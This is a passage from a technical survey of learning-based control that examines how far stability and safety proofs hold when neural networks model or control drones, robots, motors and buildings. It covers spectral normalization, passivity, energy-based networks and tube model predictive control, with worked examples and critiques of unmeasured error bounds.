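where v_r is the planned velocity adjusted for the current position error, K_v is a matrix of feedback gains, and f̂_a is the network's prediction. If the rotors deliver this force, substituting it into Newton's law gives

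m ṡ = −K_v s + ε, with ε = f_a − f̂_a

The known physics cancels out, leaving only the network's error to push the drone off its path. An engineer wrote this control law by hand, so Neural-Lander is a learned model inside a conventional controller. A network that corrects the motor commands directly raises other problems, which a later section covers.

There is a circularity in the calculation. The predicted force depends on the motor commands, and the commands depend on the predicted force. Shi and colleagues feed the previous commands to the network and compute new ones from its answer. To see when this works, suppose the required thrust T has to satisfy T = 10 − 0.5T. Starting from 0, repeated substitution gives 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on toward the solution, 6.67. With 1.5 in place of 0.5, it gives 10, −5, 17.5 and runs away. The slope has to be below one, and for the drone this condition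 is

σ(B₀⁻¹) L_a < 1

The matrix B₀ converts squared motor speeds into thrust and torques, σ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and L_a is the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Spectral normalization

To keep L_a small, Shi and colleagues used spectral normalization, the rescaling of weight matrices mentioned in the first section. For a network with n weight matrices and a chosen limit γ, training replaces each matrix W by

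W × γ^(1/n) / σ(W)

Every matrix then has norm γ^(1/n), so the product of the norms is γ, and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most γ. With five matrices and γ = 2, for example, each norm becomes 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, so a matrix that started with norm 3 is divided by about 2.6.

The limit makes the command calculation converge if γ is small enough. The stability proof also relies on this limit. The controller always uses a prediction computed for the previous commands, u_{k−1}, even though the motors are about to receive u_k. This prediction differs from the one for u_k by at most L_a |u_k − u_{k−1}|.

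### The theorem

The proof assumes that the planned position, velocity and acceleration are bounded, that the commands change by at most ρ|s| from one step to the next for some small number ρ, and that the network's error is at most some number ε_m throughout a bounded region of states and commands.

The Lyapunov function is V = ½m|s|². Write λ_min(K_v) for the smallest eigenvalue of K_v, which is the feedback gain in the weakest direction. Then

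V̇ ≤ −λ_min(K_v)|s|² + L_a ρ|s|² + ε_m|s|

The first term is the feedback, the second is the outdated prediction, and the third is the network's error. If λ_min(K_v) is greater than L_a ρ, V falls whenever |s| exceeds ε_m / (λ_min(K_v) − L_a ρ). The position error then converges exponentially to a ball of radius

ε_m / (λ_min(Λ) (λ_min(K_v) − L_a ρ))

This is input-to-state stability, with the network's error as the disturbance.

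As an invented example, let λ_min(K_v) = 6, L_a = 2, ρ = 0.5, λ_min(Λ) = 2 and ε_m = 0.5 newtons, with the other quantities in matching metric units. The radius is 0.5 / (2 × (6 − 1)) = 0.05, so the drone ends up within 5 cm of its path. If L_a were 10, the radius would be 25 cm, and if it were 12, the proof would fail.

The formula also covers a drone without a network. L_a is then zero, and ε_m is the largest value of f_a. If that is 3 newtons, the radius is 3 / (2 × 6), or 25 cm, so the network in the example reduces the guaranteed radius by a factor of five. But if the network is wrong by 4 newtons in even one corner of the region, the guaranteed radius becomes 40 cm, which is worse than with no network, however accurate the network is elsewhere.

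### How well do the assumptions hold?

Shi and colleagues give no value for ε_m. They support the assumption by noting that networks tend to generalize well to data from almost the same distribution as the training data. That claim is about typical errors, and the distribution also changes when the new controller takes over from the pilot.

Spectral normalization alone doesn't bound the network's error. For example, a network that always outputs zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but its error is all of f_a. A tight limit can increase ε_m, because a network with gentle slopes can't follow a force that changes abruptly. To get an error bound from a slope limit, an engineer also needs sufficiently closely spaced measurements and a limit on how sharply the real force can vary, as a later section explains.

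Shi and colleagues' training flight contained vertical speeds between −1 and 1 metres per second. They also plotted the network's predictions for descents at 1 to 2 metres per second, and took the smoothness of the normalized network as a sign that it generalizes. The plot shows no measured forces at those speeds, so a smooth but wrong prediction would look just as good. They conclude that the stability guarantee "also implies generalization to unseen domains". The guarantee can't imply this, because the theorem requires a bound on the network's error in those domains.

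The paper describes the stability as global, but ε_m applies only inside the bounded region, so someone also has to check that the drone never leaves it. The theorem doesn't include such a check, unlike the scooter example in the first section.

The assumption about commands is also stronger than it looks. When the drone is exactly on its path, s is zero, so the commands can't change under this assumption, but a drone following a curve has to keep changing them. Shi and colleagues' argument supports the weaker claim that the commands change by at most a small constant c per step. If the assumption allows a change of up to ρ|s| + c, the same proof works with ε_m + L_a c in place of ε_m.

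The treatment of attitude is harder to repair. A drone has to tilt before it can push sideways, but the equation for s assumes that the requested force appears immediately, so an engineer can't simply turn up the feedback. With λ_min(K_v) = 60 in the invented example, the formula gives 4 mm, but a real drone might start to oscillate because its attitude lags behind the commands. *Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning for Adaptive Quadrotor Control Under a Rotor-Command Activity Budget* (2026) is unusually explicit about this limit. Its theorem covers an idealised position loop, and the paper states that the result doesn't establish stability of the attitude loop or of the position and attitude controllers running together in discrete steps. It adds that Gaussian sensor noise is unbounded, so a theorem about bounded errors gives no guarantee under such noise.

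### The flights

In ten take-offs and landings, Neural-Lander's controller without the network struggled to reach the ground and ended with a height error of 0.13 m. Adding the network reduced this error to about zero and cut sideways drift by as much as 90%. A linear model in place of the network reduced the height error, but the drone still couldn't land.

In a harder test, the drone flew an ellipse that passed over the edge of a table, where the ground effect stops abruptly. A new network reduced the height error from 0.153 m to 0.027 m. It also took horizontal position as an input and was trained on another manual flight around the same table. Because it had learned this table's location, the result is little evidence of how well the network would work over an unfamiliar one.

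When Shi and colleagues left out spectral normalization, the controller sometimes produced unexpected outputs and the drone crashed. This fits the theory, since a steep network can break both the command calculation and the stability margin, but the result doesn't show which of the two failed.

### Neural-Fly adapts to the wind

A fixed network can't know how hard the wind is blowing. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the unknown force into two factors:

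f ≈ φ(q, q̇) a(w)

The network φ depends on the drone's position q and velocity q̇ and stays fixed during flight. The coefficients a depend on the wind w, and the controller updates them continuously. Training used 12 minutes of flight, two minutes at each of six wind speeds up to 6.1 metres per second. A second network was trained to predict the wind speed from φ's output, and φ was trained to make this prediction harder, so that information about the wind would go into the coefficients.

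The theorem again gives an error ball. Its size depends on the sensor noise, how large the coefficients are, how fast the wind changes them, and the representation error d, which is the force left over after choosing the best coefficients for the current wind. This result is stronger than Neural-Lander's because one set of weights no longer has to predict the force correctly in every wind, as long as some mixture of the learned functions fits each wind. The proof also doesn't require the flight path to keep exercising every coefficient, which many older adaptive controllers need.

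But d has the same role here as ε_m did earlier, and nobody measured its maximum either. O'Connell and colleagues prove that a large enough network can make d as small as desired for any sufficiently smooth force, but this doesn't show that training found such a network.

Neural-Fly was tested on a drone in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, about twice the strongest training wind. In the strongest wind, its mean error on a figure of eight was 8.7 cm, against 21.6 cm for a conventional nonlinear controller. A fairer comparison is with incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, which estimates the unknown force from recent measurements and uses no trained network. In still air, Neural-Fly's error was 2.9 cm and the inversion method's was 6.3 cm. In the strongest wind, the errors were 8.7 and 10.1 cm, so the network lost most of its advantage outside the training range.

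He, Choudhary and Shi (2024), in *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees*, updated every layer of the network in flight. Tracking in strong, changing wind improved by 19 to 39% over other adaptive controllers. Their proof covers a much more flexible learner than earlier proofs did, but it needs the extra assumption that the network's output changes almost linearly as its weights move toward their ideal values, with a bounded remainder. They argue that their training method makes this true for the conditions in the training set. They also assume a bound on the error that would remain with the ideal weights.

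### Better performance without a better proof

Much of the recent work improves flying or walking but adds little to what is known about stability. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) adds learned accelerations to the rigid-body equations and trains them during flight to minimise one-step prediction error, but this doesn't limit the largest error. In *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026), Hsieh, Yang and colleagues flew two small drones one above the other, where the upper drone's downwash disturbs the lower one. Adding learned forces, trained on under 30 seconds of data, reduced the average tracking error by 31%.

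Their design does guarantee something about the model. The learned force depends only on the drones' positions and velocities, so the controller can calculate the thrust directly:

thrust = |m(a − g) − f̂|

where a is the acceleration it wants. Neural-Lander needed repeated substitution because f̂ also depended on the motor commands. Hsieh and colleagues avoid that, and with it the need for a slope limit in this step, whatever weights the network has. The price is that the model can't represent a force that varies with rotor speed, so any such force becomes part of the error.

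Legged robots are harder to analyse because the forces jump when a foot hits the ground, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Thruster-Enhanced Locomotion* (2025) deals with this by having a network for each leg predict both a force and the probability of contact. The product of the two is the leg's contribution to the predictive controller's model.

*Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Zhang and Tzoumas, 2025) proves a bound on regret for a four-legged robot that learns unknown forces while walking. Regret is the robot's total cost minus that of an ideal controller that knows the forces in advance. Over T steps, it grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero, but halving the bound on that average takes 16 times as many steps. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the estimated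 systems are stable, which is close to what a safety engineer would want proved.

The tests were all simulations, and they omitted the algorithm's step for keeping the learned parameters within a fixed limit. The simulated robot tracked its path up to 67% better than with the nominal model. Zhou and colleagues say the robot can still fail with an 8 kg load on ground with changing friction, because of unexpected contacts and sudden changes in where the feet land.

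### Correcting the network in flight

*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) changed what the proof has to assume about the network. Its controller adds an extended state observer, a standard piece of control software that compares the predicted motion with the measured motion and attributes the difference to an unknown force. The network first predicts the force, and the observer then estimates the network's error. If the prediction is off by a constant 4 newtons, the observer estimates and removes that error, whereas in Neural-Lander's theorem the full 4 newtons would count as network error.

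The proof therefore needs no ε_m. It assumes instead that the true disturbance changes at a bounded rate and that the motor commands do too. The software enforces the second condition by limiting how much the commands can change per step. The Lipschitz constant L_N now does more than before, because it limits how fast the network's output can change as the drone moves, whether or not the output is accurate. Apart from a term that grows with the drone's tracking and estimation errors, the unexplained force changes no faster than

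L₁ + L_N C_z

where L₁ is the assumed limit for the true disturbance and C_z depends on the planned path and the command limit. This is a real improvement, although L₁ is also an assumption. A drone that flies quickly off the edge of a table meets a very fast change in force.

With fixed gains, the expression is smallest, and the guarantee tightest, when L_N is zero, which means the network ignores its inputs and contributes nothing. The theorem therefore only limits the harm a network can do, and any benefit has to be shown in flight tests.

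Zhang and colleagues compared four controllers. Those that used a network all used the one trained on ordinary landings. The table gives height errors in centimetres, averaged over five trials for the landings and five laps for the fast flight.

| Controller | Landing on flat ground | Landing beside a slope | Fast flight near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedback | 10.95 | not given | 4.08 |
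| Feedback and network, as in Neural-Lander | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| Feedback and observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| Feedback, network and observer | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |

On flat ground, the network and observer together did best by a wide margin. In fast flight, the network on its own made the drone less accurate than plain feedback, as was possible under the formula with the 4-newton error. In both unfamiliar conditions, the network and observer together did worse than the observer alone. The designers of the competing method ran only a few trials, but this last result counts against their own design. After they retrained the network on 30 seconds of the fast flight, its error with the observer fell to 0.89 cm, less than half that of the observer alone.

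In tests of different Lipschitz limits, 1.0 gave the smallest error on flat ground. A limit of 0.2 was too restrictive for the network to learn the ground effect, and 2.0 made the network too sensitive to noise. Beside the slope, 0.5 gave the smallest error, but at 0.63 cm it was about the same as with no network.

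## Which properties hold whatever the network learns?

Most of the drone proofs depend on a bound on the trained network's error that nobody measured. An engineer can sometimes avoid needing such a bound by choosing a network structure that guarantees the desired property whatever the weights are. Mass balances and bounded slopes gave process engineers guarantees of this kind. For machines that move, the guarantees mostly concern energy. In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues (2023) regard the ability to enforce conservation laws, stability or dissipation by design as the main advantage of energy-based networks. These guarantees need no test data and still hold after retraining, but many apply only to the model, and the plant may behave differently.

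### Models that conserve energy

Take a mass on a spring without friction, with position q and momentum p. Its total energy H(q, p), called the Hamiltonian, determines how it moves:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network to output H and computed the motion from its derivatives. By the chain rule,

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

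The terms cancel for any smooth function H, so even an untrained network conserves its own H. An ordinary network trained on the same spring predicted motion that spiralled inward, as if there were friction.

But the conserved quantity may not be the real energy. If the network learns twice the correct stiffness, the predicted mass will always oscillate 41% too fast, even though the learned energy is perfectly conserved. The guarantee also applies only to the differential equations, so energy conservation can fail when they are simulated. With unit mass and stiffness and steps of 0.1 seconds, the simplest integration method multiplies the energy by 1.01 at each step, so it grows 2.7-fold in ten seconds.

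Lagrangian networks use velocities instead of momenta, which suits robots because their sensors measure position and speed. *Deep Lagrangian Networks* (2019) describes one that learned the dynamics of a real seven-joint Barrett WAM arm while controlling it, starting from random weights. It controlled the arm better than an analytic model and other learned models, and it extrapolated to new trajectories. *Deep Lagrangian Networks for end-to-end learning* (Lutter, Listmann and Peters, 2019) extends the design to guarantee energy conservation and passivity, but the guarantee covers only "the learned representation". Most Hamiltonian networks have modelled systems with few dimensions, according to *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (2025).

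Real machines have friction, so a model that conserves energy exactly is wrong about them. *Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations* (2024) adds a damping matrix R:

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H

Here ∇H is the gradient of H, the vector of its slopes. The matrix J satisfies Jᵀ = −J, so it only moves energy between parts of the system, while R removes it. The energy therefore changes at the rate −∇HᵀR∇H, which can't be positive if R is positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀRx ≥ 0 for every vector x. If H also has a single lowest point, it is a Lyapunov function of the model.

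### Models that always settle

Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train a model together with its own Lyapunov function. One network proposes a rate of change f̂(x), and another outputs V(x), whose form guarantees that it is zero at rest and has no other low point. The model then uses

f = f̂ − ∇V × max(0, ∇V·f̂ + αV) / |∇V|²

where α is the required rate of decay. If the proposed motion already lowers V fast enough, the maximum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula removes just enough of the uphill motion. To prove stability, multiply both sides by ∇V:

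dV/dt = ∇V·f = ∇V·f̂ − max(0, ∇V·f̂ + αV) ≤ −αV

So V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−αt). Because V lies between two multiples of |x|², the state also decays exponentially. The proof works for any finite weights.

The formula can also replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. Let V = x² and α = 1, and suppose that at x = 1 the network outputs a rate of +3. The gradient of V is 2, so the model's rate is 3 − 2 × (6 + 1)/4 = −0.5. If x is the tilt of a scooter with its motor off, +3 may well be right, but the model predicts that the scooter will right itself. More data can't fix this, because no setting of the weights lets the model predict a fall.

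Even a pendulum with friction doesn't quite fit the model, because a pendulum balanced exactly upright stays there and the model must predict that it leaves. Manek and Kolter trained on simulated pendulums. On one with eight links, their model's error shrank late in the simulation, as one would expect if the true and predicted pendulums both come to rest, while an ordinary network's error kept growing. They acknowledge that their problem is easier than stabilising a known system, since they can force the learned dynamics to be stable.

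*Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) adds a third network, the controller, and applies the same kind of correction to the model with this controller running, so the modelled loop is stable by construction. The modelled loop would be stable even if the controller pushed the system the wrong way, because the formula adjusts the model to compensate. Its stability is therefore evidence about the controller only once someone has bounded the model's error.

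*Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration* (2023) uses a model of Manek and Kolter's type to plan a robot's motions instead of describing a plant. The model's stability is directly useful because it ensures that the planned motion ends at the goal, although the robot still has to follow the plan.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so errors can build up. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, designed a class of them in which every network is *contracting*. Two copies that receive the same inputs but start in different states approach each other:

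|x_k − x′_k| ≤ C ρ^k |x_0 − x′_0|, with ρ < 1

Contraction follows if a certain matrix built from the weights is positive definite. The software trains an unrestricted matrix X and derives the weights from XᵀX + εI, which is positive definite for every X. In one dimension this is like storing a number as x² + ε to keep it positive.

*On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) explains why incremental input-to-state stability, a close relative of contraction, matters for a plant model. The network's internal state usually has no physical meaning, so its correct initial value is unknown. With this stability property, the effect of a wrong initial state fades over time.

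Revay and colleagues' networks can also satisfy a chosen limit on their Lipschitz constant. In a test on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter, the network without a limit had an error of 16.2%. A limit of 40 raised the error to 20.1%, and a limit of 10 raised it to 30.0%. With the limit at 10, a search found input changes that the network amplified 8.8 times, so the guaranteed limit was close to the network's actual maximum.

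Contraction is again a property of the learned model, but Revay and colleagues also show how to use it in a control loop when the plant is linear and its model is known. An ordinary controller stabilises the plant. The network receives the difference between the measured output and the plant model's prediction, and adds a correction to the controller's action. If the plant model is exact, its prediction includes the effect of the correction, so the correction does not affect the difference. No feedback loop then passes through the network, so any contracting network leaves the system stable.

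If the model is inexact, the cancellation is incomplete, so corrections affect the network's later inputs and the proof again requires an error bound. Schoellig and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which treats the mismatch as a disturbance and uses incremental stability to show that the system ends up near the intended motion.

### A stable feedforward controller

The gap between model and plant matters less for properties of the controller, because the analysed controller is the software that runs on the machine. Bolderman, Butler and colleagues (2023) prove such a property for a feedforward controller in *Physics-guided neural networks for feedforward control with input-to-state-stability guarantees*. The feedforward controller computes the motor's input from the planned motion, and a separate feedback controller corrects the remaining error.

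Their design adds a network to a physical formula, and both parts may use the controller's own earlier outputs. With one earlier output, it looks like this:

u_k = a u_{k−1} + b r_k + N(r_k, u_{k−1})

Here r is the planned motion and N is the network, which outputs zero when its inputs are zero. Suppose that changing u_{k−1} by one unit changes N by at most K. If |a| + K < 1, the influence of earlier outputs fades, and a bounded plan produces a bounded motor input. Bolderman and colleagues use a Lyapunov function to prove the general version, and their condition reduces to |a| + K < 1 in this simple case. With a = 0.8, K must be below 0.2. The condition does not limit how steeply N responds to the planned motion, so it is milder than a spectral limit on the whole network.

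Engineers can check the condition after training or impose it during training. It can't be met if |a| is 1 or more, which happens when exactly inverting the plant's dynamics gives an unstable formula. Bolderman and colleagues offer three ways to retrain:

| Option | What changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete retraining | Refit the physical formula with more of the future plan as input, then train the network under the limit | The controller must know the plan far enough ahead |
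| Partial retraining | Keep only the stable part of the formula's dependence on earlier outputs, and refit the rest | A good inverse depends on the data |
| Stable approximation | Replace the unstable formula with a standard approximation | The approximation adds tracking error |

They tested the design on a linear motor from a lithography machine, which is used to make computer chips. The design roughly halved the average tracking error compared with the physical formula alone. But this controller doesn't use its earlier outputs, so the theorem wasn't needed to show that it was stable.

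The stability condition mattered only in a simulation of a mass with the motor on one side of its centre and the sensor on the other. With the standard approximation, adding the network reduced the typical error from 0.38 to 0.14 mm. Complete retraining, with an extra 20 milliseconds of the plan available in advance, reduced it from 0.40 to 0.07 mm. A machine that repeats a programmed movement can easily provide its plan early, but this is impossible for a machine that has to react to a person.

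Boundedness also doesn't make the motor input correct. The training data covered positions only up to about 0.10 m, because the team considered it unsafe to use the motor's full range while adding random inputs. At 0.15 m, the tracking error rose sharply. Penalising the network for departing from the physical formula at positions missing from the training data largely solved the problem in the tests, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that it will.

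### When the plant is passive

A learned feedback controller is harder to analyse, because its outputs affect its later inputs through the plant. *Passivity* makes this manageable. A passive system never gives out more energy than was stored in it or put into it. *Compliance while resisting* (2025), on a controller for robots that people touch, gives a short example. A mass M moves at speed v under an outside force f, against a resistance that absorbs power g(v):

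d/dt (½Mv²) = v f − g(v)

Since g(v) is never negative, the mass gains at most the energy that the force supplies. This is true for every value of M.

A robot joint works the same way, with motor torque u and angular speed ω in place of force and speed. Gravity and inertia convert energy from one form to another, and friction removes some of it, so the arm's energy E satisfies dE/dt ≤ uω. Now let a learned controller measure ω and apply the torque u = −c. Suppose its form guarantees

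dH_c/dt ≤ cω − εc²

where H_c is an energy-like number computed by the software and never negative, and ε is positive. Control theorists call this strict output passivity. Adding the two inequalities gives

d/dt (E + H_c) ≤ −cω + cω − εc² = −εc²

The total never rises. It contains no masses, lengths or friction coefficients, so this result holds even if the engineer's model of the arm is badly wrong. The loop's stability is therefore a verification foothold in the sense of the first section.

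Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Neural Distributed Controllers with Port-Hamiltonian Structures*, show how to build such a controller. A port-Hamiltonian system is a Hamiltonian system with damping and a connection to the outside:

dξ/dt = (J − D)∇H_c(ξ) + Gω, with c = Gᵀ∇H_c(ξ)

ξ is the controller's internal state, and a network supplies H_c. The energy H_c changes at the rate cω − ∇H_cᵀD∇H_c. If the damping D is at least ε times the largest eigenvalue of GGᵀ, the last term is at least ε|c|², and strict passivity follows whatever the other weights are. The guarantee therefore holds during training as well, when most learned controllers are at their least predictable.

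Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate's theorem limits the controller's response to a disturbance in its measurements when the plant is passive. Apart from the effect of the starting state, the size of the response is at most 1/ε times the size of the disturbance, where size means the square root of the sum of squares over time. Their test was a simulation of coupled oscillators. A later paper, *Neural Port-Hamiltonian Models for Nonlinear Distributed Control* (2024), extends the guarantees to differences between two runs.

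A machine can be stable in this sense and still fail at its job. The pendulum model of the scooter is passive too. Its energy is ½mL²ω² + mgL cos θ, and falling over converts potential energy into kinetic energy. An engineer can fix this by adding a hand-written spring torque −kθ, which stores the energy ½kθ². If k is greater than mgL, the total energy is lowest when the scooter is upright. For an 80 kg rider whose weight acts one metre above the pivot, mgL is about 785 newton-metres per radian. The proof needs only an upper limit on mgL, and its only requirement on friction is that it opposes the motion.

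The learned part can damp motion, but it can't replace the spring because it can't support a weight indefinitely. When the scooter stands still, ω is zero and strict passivity gives dH_c/dt ≤ −εc², so holding a constant torque would eventually use up all the stored energy.

### What one extra term can do

Suppose the hand-written controller is −kθ − 2ω, and an engineer adds an ordinary network r(θ, ω) to improve tracking. With the spring's energy included in E, the balance becomes

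dE/dt ≤ −2ω² + ωr

Without r, the energy can't rise. But if the network outputs 3ω in some state, the right-hand side is +ω², and the controller may be driving the motion instead of damping it. The network may be accurate everywhere in the training data and still output 3ω in a state the data doesn't include. The same calculation applies to a passive model, where adding one unrestricted residual removes the guarantee.

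A limit on the added power restores it. If the software enforces ωr ≤ 1.5ω², then

dE/dt ≤ −0.5ω²

The network can still apply any amount of braking torque, but its torque in the direction of motion can be at most 1.5 times the speed. A continuous r must then be zero whenever ω is zero, so it can't learn to compensate for an unknown weight. To allow this compensation, a second network can output a nonnegative potential P(θ), and the controller can add the torque −dP/dθ. The power of this added torque is exactly −dP/dt, so the energy balance still holds if P is counted as stored energy. However, the resting position may move because the lowest point of the total energy changes.

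An *energy tank* is less restrictive. The software tracks how much energy the learned policy may still add, and stops the policy from adding more when none is left. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) uses a tank this way and stresses that the flow rate must also be limited. Even a tank of only five joules would deliver five kilowatts if it emptied in one millisecond.

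Hand-written terms can also break passivity. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) analyses a passive robot controller that changes its torque to respect a constraint. The robot stays passive only while a certain inequality holds for its position and velocity. Otherwise it becomes stiff and enforces the constraint. An engineer may well prefer this if avoiding a collision with a person matters more than keeping the collision gentle.

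### Delay, sampling and active parts

The energy argument assumes that the torque acts immediately. If it arrives τ seconds late, a damper applies −dω(t − τ). When the joint vibrates with a period of 2τ, the delayed speed has the opposite sign to the current one, so the damper adds energy. Averaged over a cycle, the damper adds energy whenever the delay is between one quarter and three quarters of the period. With a delay of 5 milliseconds, it adds energy to vibrations between 50 and 150 cycles per second.

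Springs are more sensitive, because a delayed spring adds energy even to slow vibrations. Averaging over a slow cycle shows that the damping has to exceed roughly the stiffness times the delay:

d > kτ

A spring of 1,000 newton-metres per radian, stiff enough for the scooter above, would need about 5 newton-metre-seconds per radian of damping at this delay. Friction in the plant contributes to that damping. The proof that the controller's equations are passive is still correct, but the delayed controller no longer satisfies those equations.

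Sampling has a similar effect. A digital controller holds each torque until the next sample, which delays it by half a sampling period on average. At 1 kHz this is 0.5 milliseconds, so the same spring needs a damping of about 0.5. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) describes passivity tests on two real seven-joint robots, one controlled at 1 kHz and the other at 8 kHz. Velocity measurements are filtered at 6 Hz on the 1 kHz robot and at 100 Hz on the 8 kHz robot. If these are simple first-order filters, they delay slow motions by about 27 and 1.6 milliseconds, far more than sampling does. The computed forces in these tests are not filtered, because filtering would distort them and might cause further passivity violations.

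The plant may also contain an energy source that the argument leaves out. Wind can push a drone, a continuous reactor constantly receives fresh reactants, and the scooter's rider can add energy at every swing by leaning in rhythm. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate point out that even stable contact with an unknown passive environment requires the controlled robot to be strictly output passive, not just passive, at the point of contact. An engineer therefore has to leave some damping there that the learned controller can't cancel.

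## Can safety be proved without trusting the learned part?

Passivity keeps a loop stable whatever the network learns, but only if the plant is passive too, and many plants aren't. Predictive control can instead let the network learn anything and restrict the actions it can lead to. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) describes a controller with two models of the same plant. The controller uses the learned model to choose the best plan and the nominal model to rule out plans that might be unsafe. The safety proof needs a bound on the nominal model's error but assumes nothing about the learned model.

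### Two models of one plant

Aswani and colleagues write the plant as

x_next = Ax + Bu + g(x, u)

where A and B are known matrices and g is the residual. The engineer chooses a set W that contains g(x, u) for every permitted state and action. In the one-dimensional scooter from the first section, A is 1.2, B is 1 and W is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. Suppose the tilt x must stay between −1 and 1.

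At every step, the software searches for a sequence of N actions. It simulates each candidate sequence twice, starting from the measured state:

nominal prediction: x̄_next = Ax̄ + Bu

learned prediction: x̃_next = Ax̃ + Bu + O(x̃, u)

O is the learned correction, which may be a neural network and may change at every step. The controller uses the learned prediction to calculate the quantity it minimizes, such as energy use or tracking error, but applies the safety limits to the nominal prediction. It then carries out the first action of the permitted sequence that minimizes this quantity.

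### The tube

The nominal prediction ignores the residual, so the real tilt will drift away from the plan. To limit the drift, Aswani and colleagues give every planned action the form u = Kx̄ + c, where K is a fixed feedback gain and the optimiser chooses only c. For the scooter, let K be −0.9 as before. If e is the gap between the real and planned tilt, then

e_next = (A + BK)e + g, or here e_next = 0.3e + r

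The gap starts at zero because the plan starts from the measured tilt. After one step it is at most 0.1, after two steps 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.13, and after three steps 0.139. This bound approaches 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. Control engineers call the band around the plan a *tube*. Without feedback the factor would be 1.2 instead of 0.3, and after seven steps the tube would be wider than the permitted range.

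The software then tightens the limits by the width of the tube. To keep the real tilt within 1, the planned tilt must stay within 0.9 after one step, 0.87 after two, 0.861 after three, and eventually about 0.857. The software also tightens the motor limits to leave some torque for the feedback. If the motor can apply a torque of at most 1, the planned torque must stay within about 0.871 late in the plan.

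A plan of N steps doesn't cover what happens afterwards, so it has to end in an invariant set Ω, also tightened by the tube. From any state in Ω, the fixed feedback alone keeps the plant within its limits forever, for every residual in W. In the example, Ω is the whole range from −1 to 1, which the scooter never leaves under this feedback, as the first section showed.

Suppose the scooter is at a tilt of 0.8, and the learned model wrongly predicts that it will right itself. Based on that prediction alone, the best action is to apply no torque. But the nominal model predicts a next tilt of 0.96 + u, which must be at most 0.9, so the controller has to apply at least 0.06 in the opposite direction. If it applies exactly 0.06, the next tilt is at most 1, even with the worst residual.

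### Why the proof ignores the learned model

The theorem assumes that at least one plan from the initial state satisfies all the tightened limits. If the controller follows such a plan for one step, the real state stays within its limits, and at least one such plan exists from the new state. The same argument then applies to every later step.

Aswani and colleagues prove that a new plan exists by reusing the old one without its first step. The real tilt differs from the planned tilt by at most 0.1, which shifts the next planned tilt by at most 0.03. That tilt had to be within 0.87, so it is now within 0.9, the limit for the first step of a new plan. The tilt after that had to be within 0.861 and shifts by at most 0.009, so it is now within 0.87, the limit for the second step. The reused plan therefore meets every limit, and the fixed feedback supplies the missing action at the end.

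The proof does not use the learned correction O, because O only affects which acceptable plan is optimal. It therefore holds even if O is a network with random weights, or if the optimiser stops before finding the optimal plan, as long as the plan it returns satisfies the limits.

This shows that the scooter never tilts too far, but not that it settles. With a bad enough network, it could wobble between −1 and 1 indefinitely. A second theorem by Aswani and colleagues shows that the state ends up near its target if the learned correction is continuous and sufficiently small, and if the cost and the nominal controller meet certain conditions.

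They also designed a bounded learned correction. It averages the residuals recorded near the current state, with some weight given to zero. If W is convex and contains zero and the recorded residuals, it also contains the correction. The correction is zero far from the data, so the learned model becomes the nominal one there. If the data eventually cover the whole region densely, the controller's actions converge in probability to those of a predictive controller that knows the true dynamics.

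The cruder model can give a better safety guarantee than the learned model, even if the learned model is much more accurate on average. Suppose we know only that the learned correction, like the true residual, lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The true residual could be 0.1 while the network outputs −0.1, so the learned model's error could be as large as 0.2. The tube would then widen to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286, and planned tilts would have to stay within 0.714. If someone could show that the learned model's error never exceeds 0.05, the tube would shrink to about 0.071, and the learned model would be the better choice for the safety check as well.

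### Buildings, a drone and a compressor

Aswani and colleagues tested the method on heating and cooling at Berkeley. In a single room, the controller learned how much heat came from people, equipment and sunlight. It used up to 30% less energy than the existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70% less on cooler days. In a seven-floor building, a variant saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day. These results show that learning can improve performance under the safety limits, but they aren't a demanding test of a safety proof, because a failure would just leave an office badly heated.

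A quadrotor experiment tested the proof's main claim more directly. The team made the learning algorithm unstable so that it would learn a wrong model, and the controller still kept the drone from crashing into the ground. When the learning worked properly, the drone overshot less and settled faster than with ordinary linear predictive control. It also caught ping-pong balls that a person threw to it.

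They also simulated a jet engine compressor, where airflow can start to oscillate and damage the engine. The learning controller reached the operating point faster than linear predictive control and performed as well as a controller that used the nonlinear equations. It took 0.9 seconds to compute each step, compared with 0.3 for the linear controller and 0.4 for the nonlinear one. The model's time step was 0.01 seconds, so none of the three could have run in real time with that code. To choose W, the team calculated a bound from the true nonlinear equations and added a safety margin by judgement. Engineers seldom have those equations for a real plant, and the next section covers how they justify W without them.

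### Safety filters for any controller

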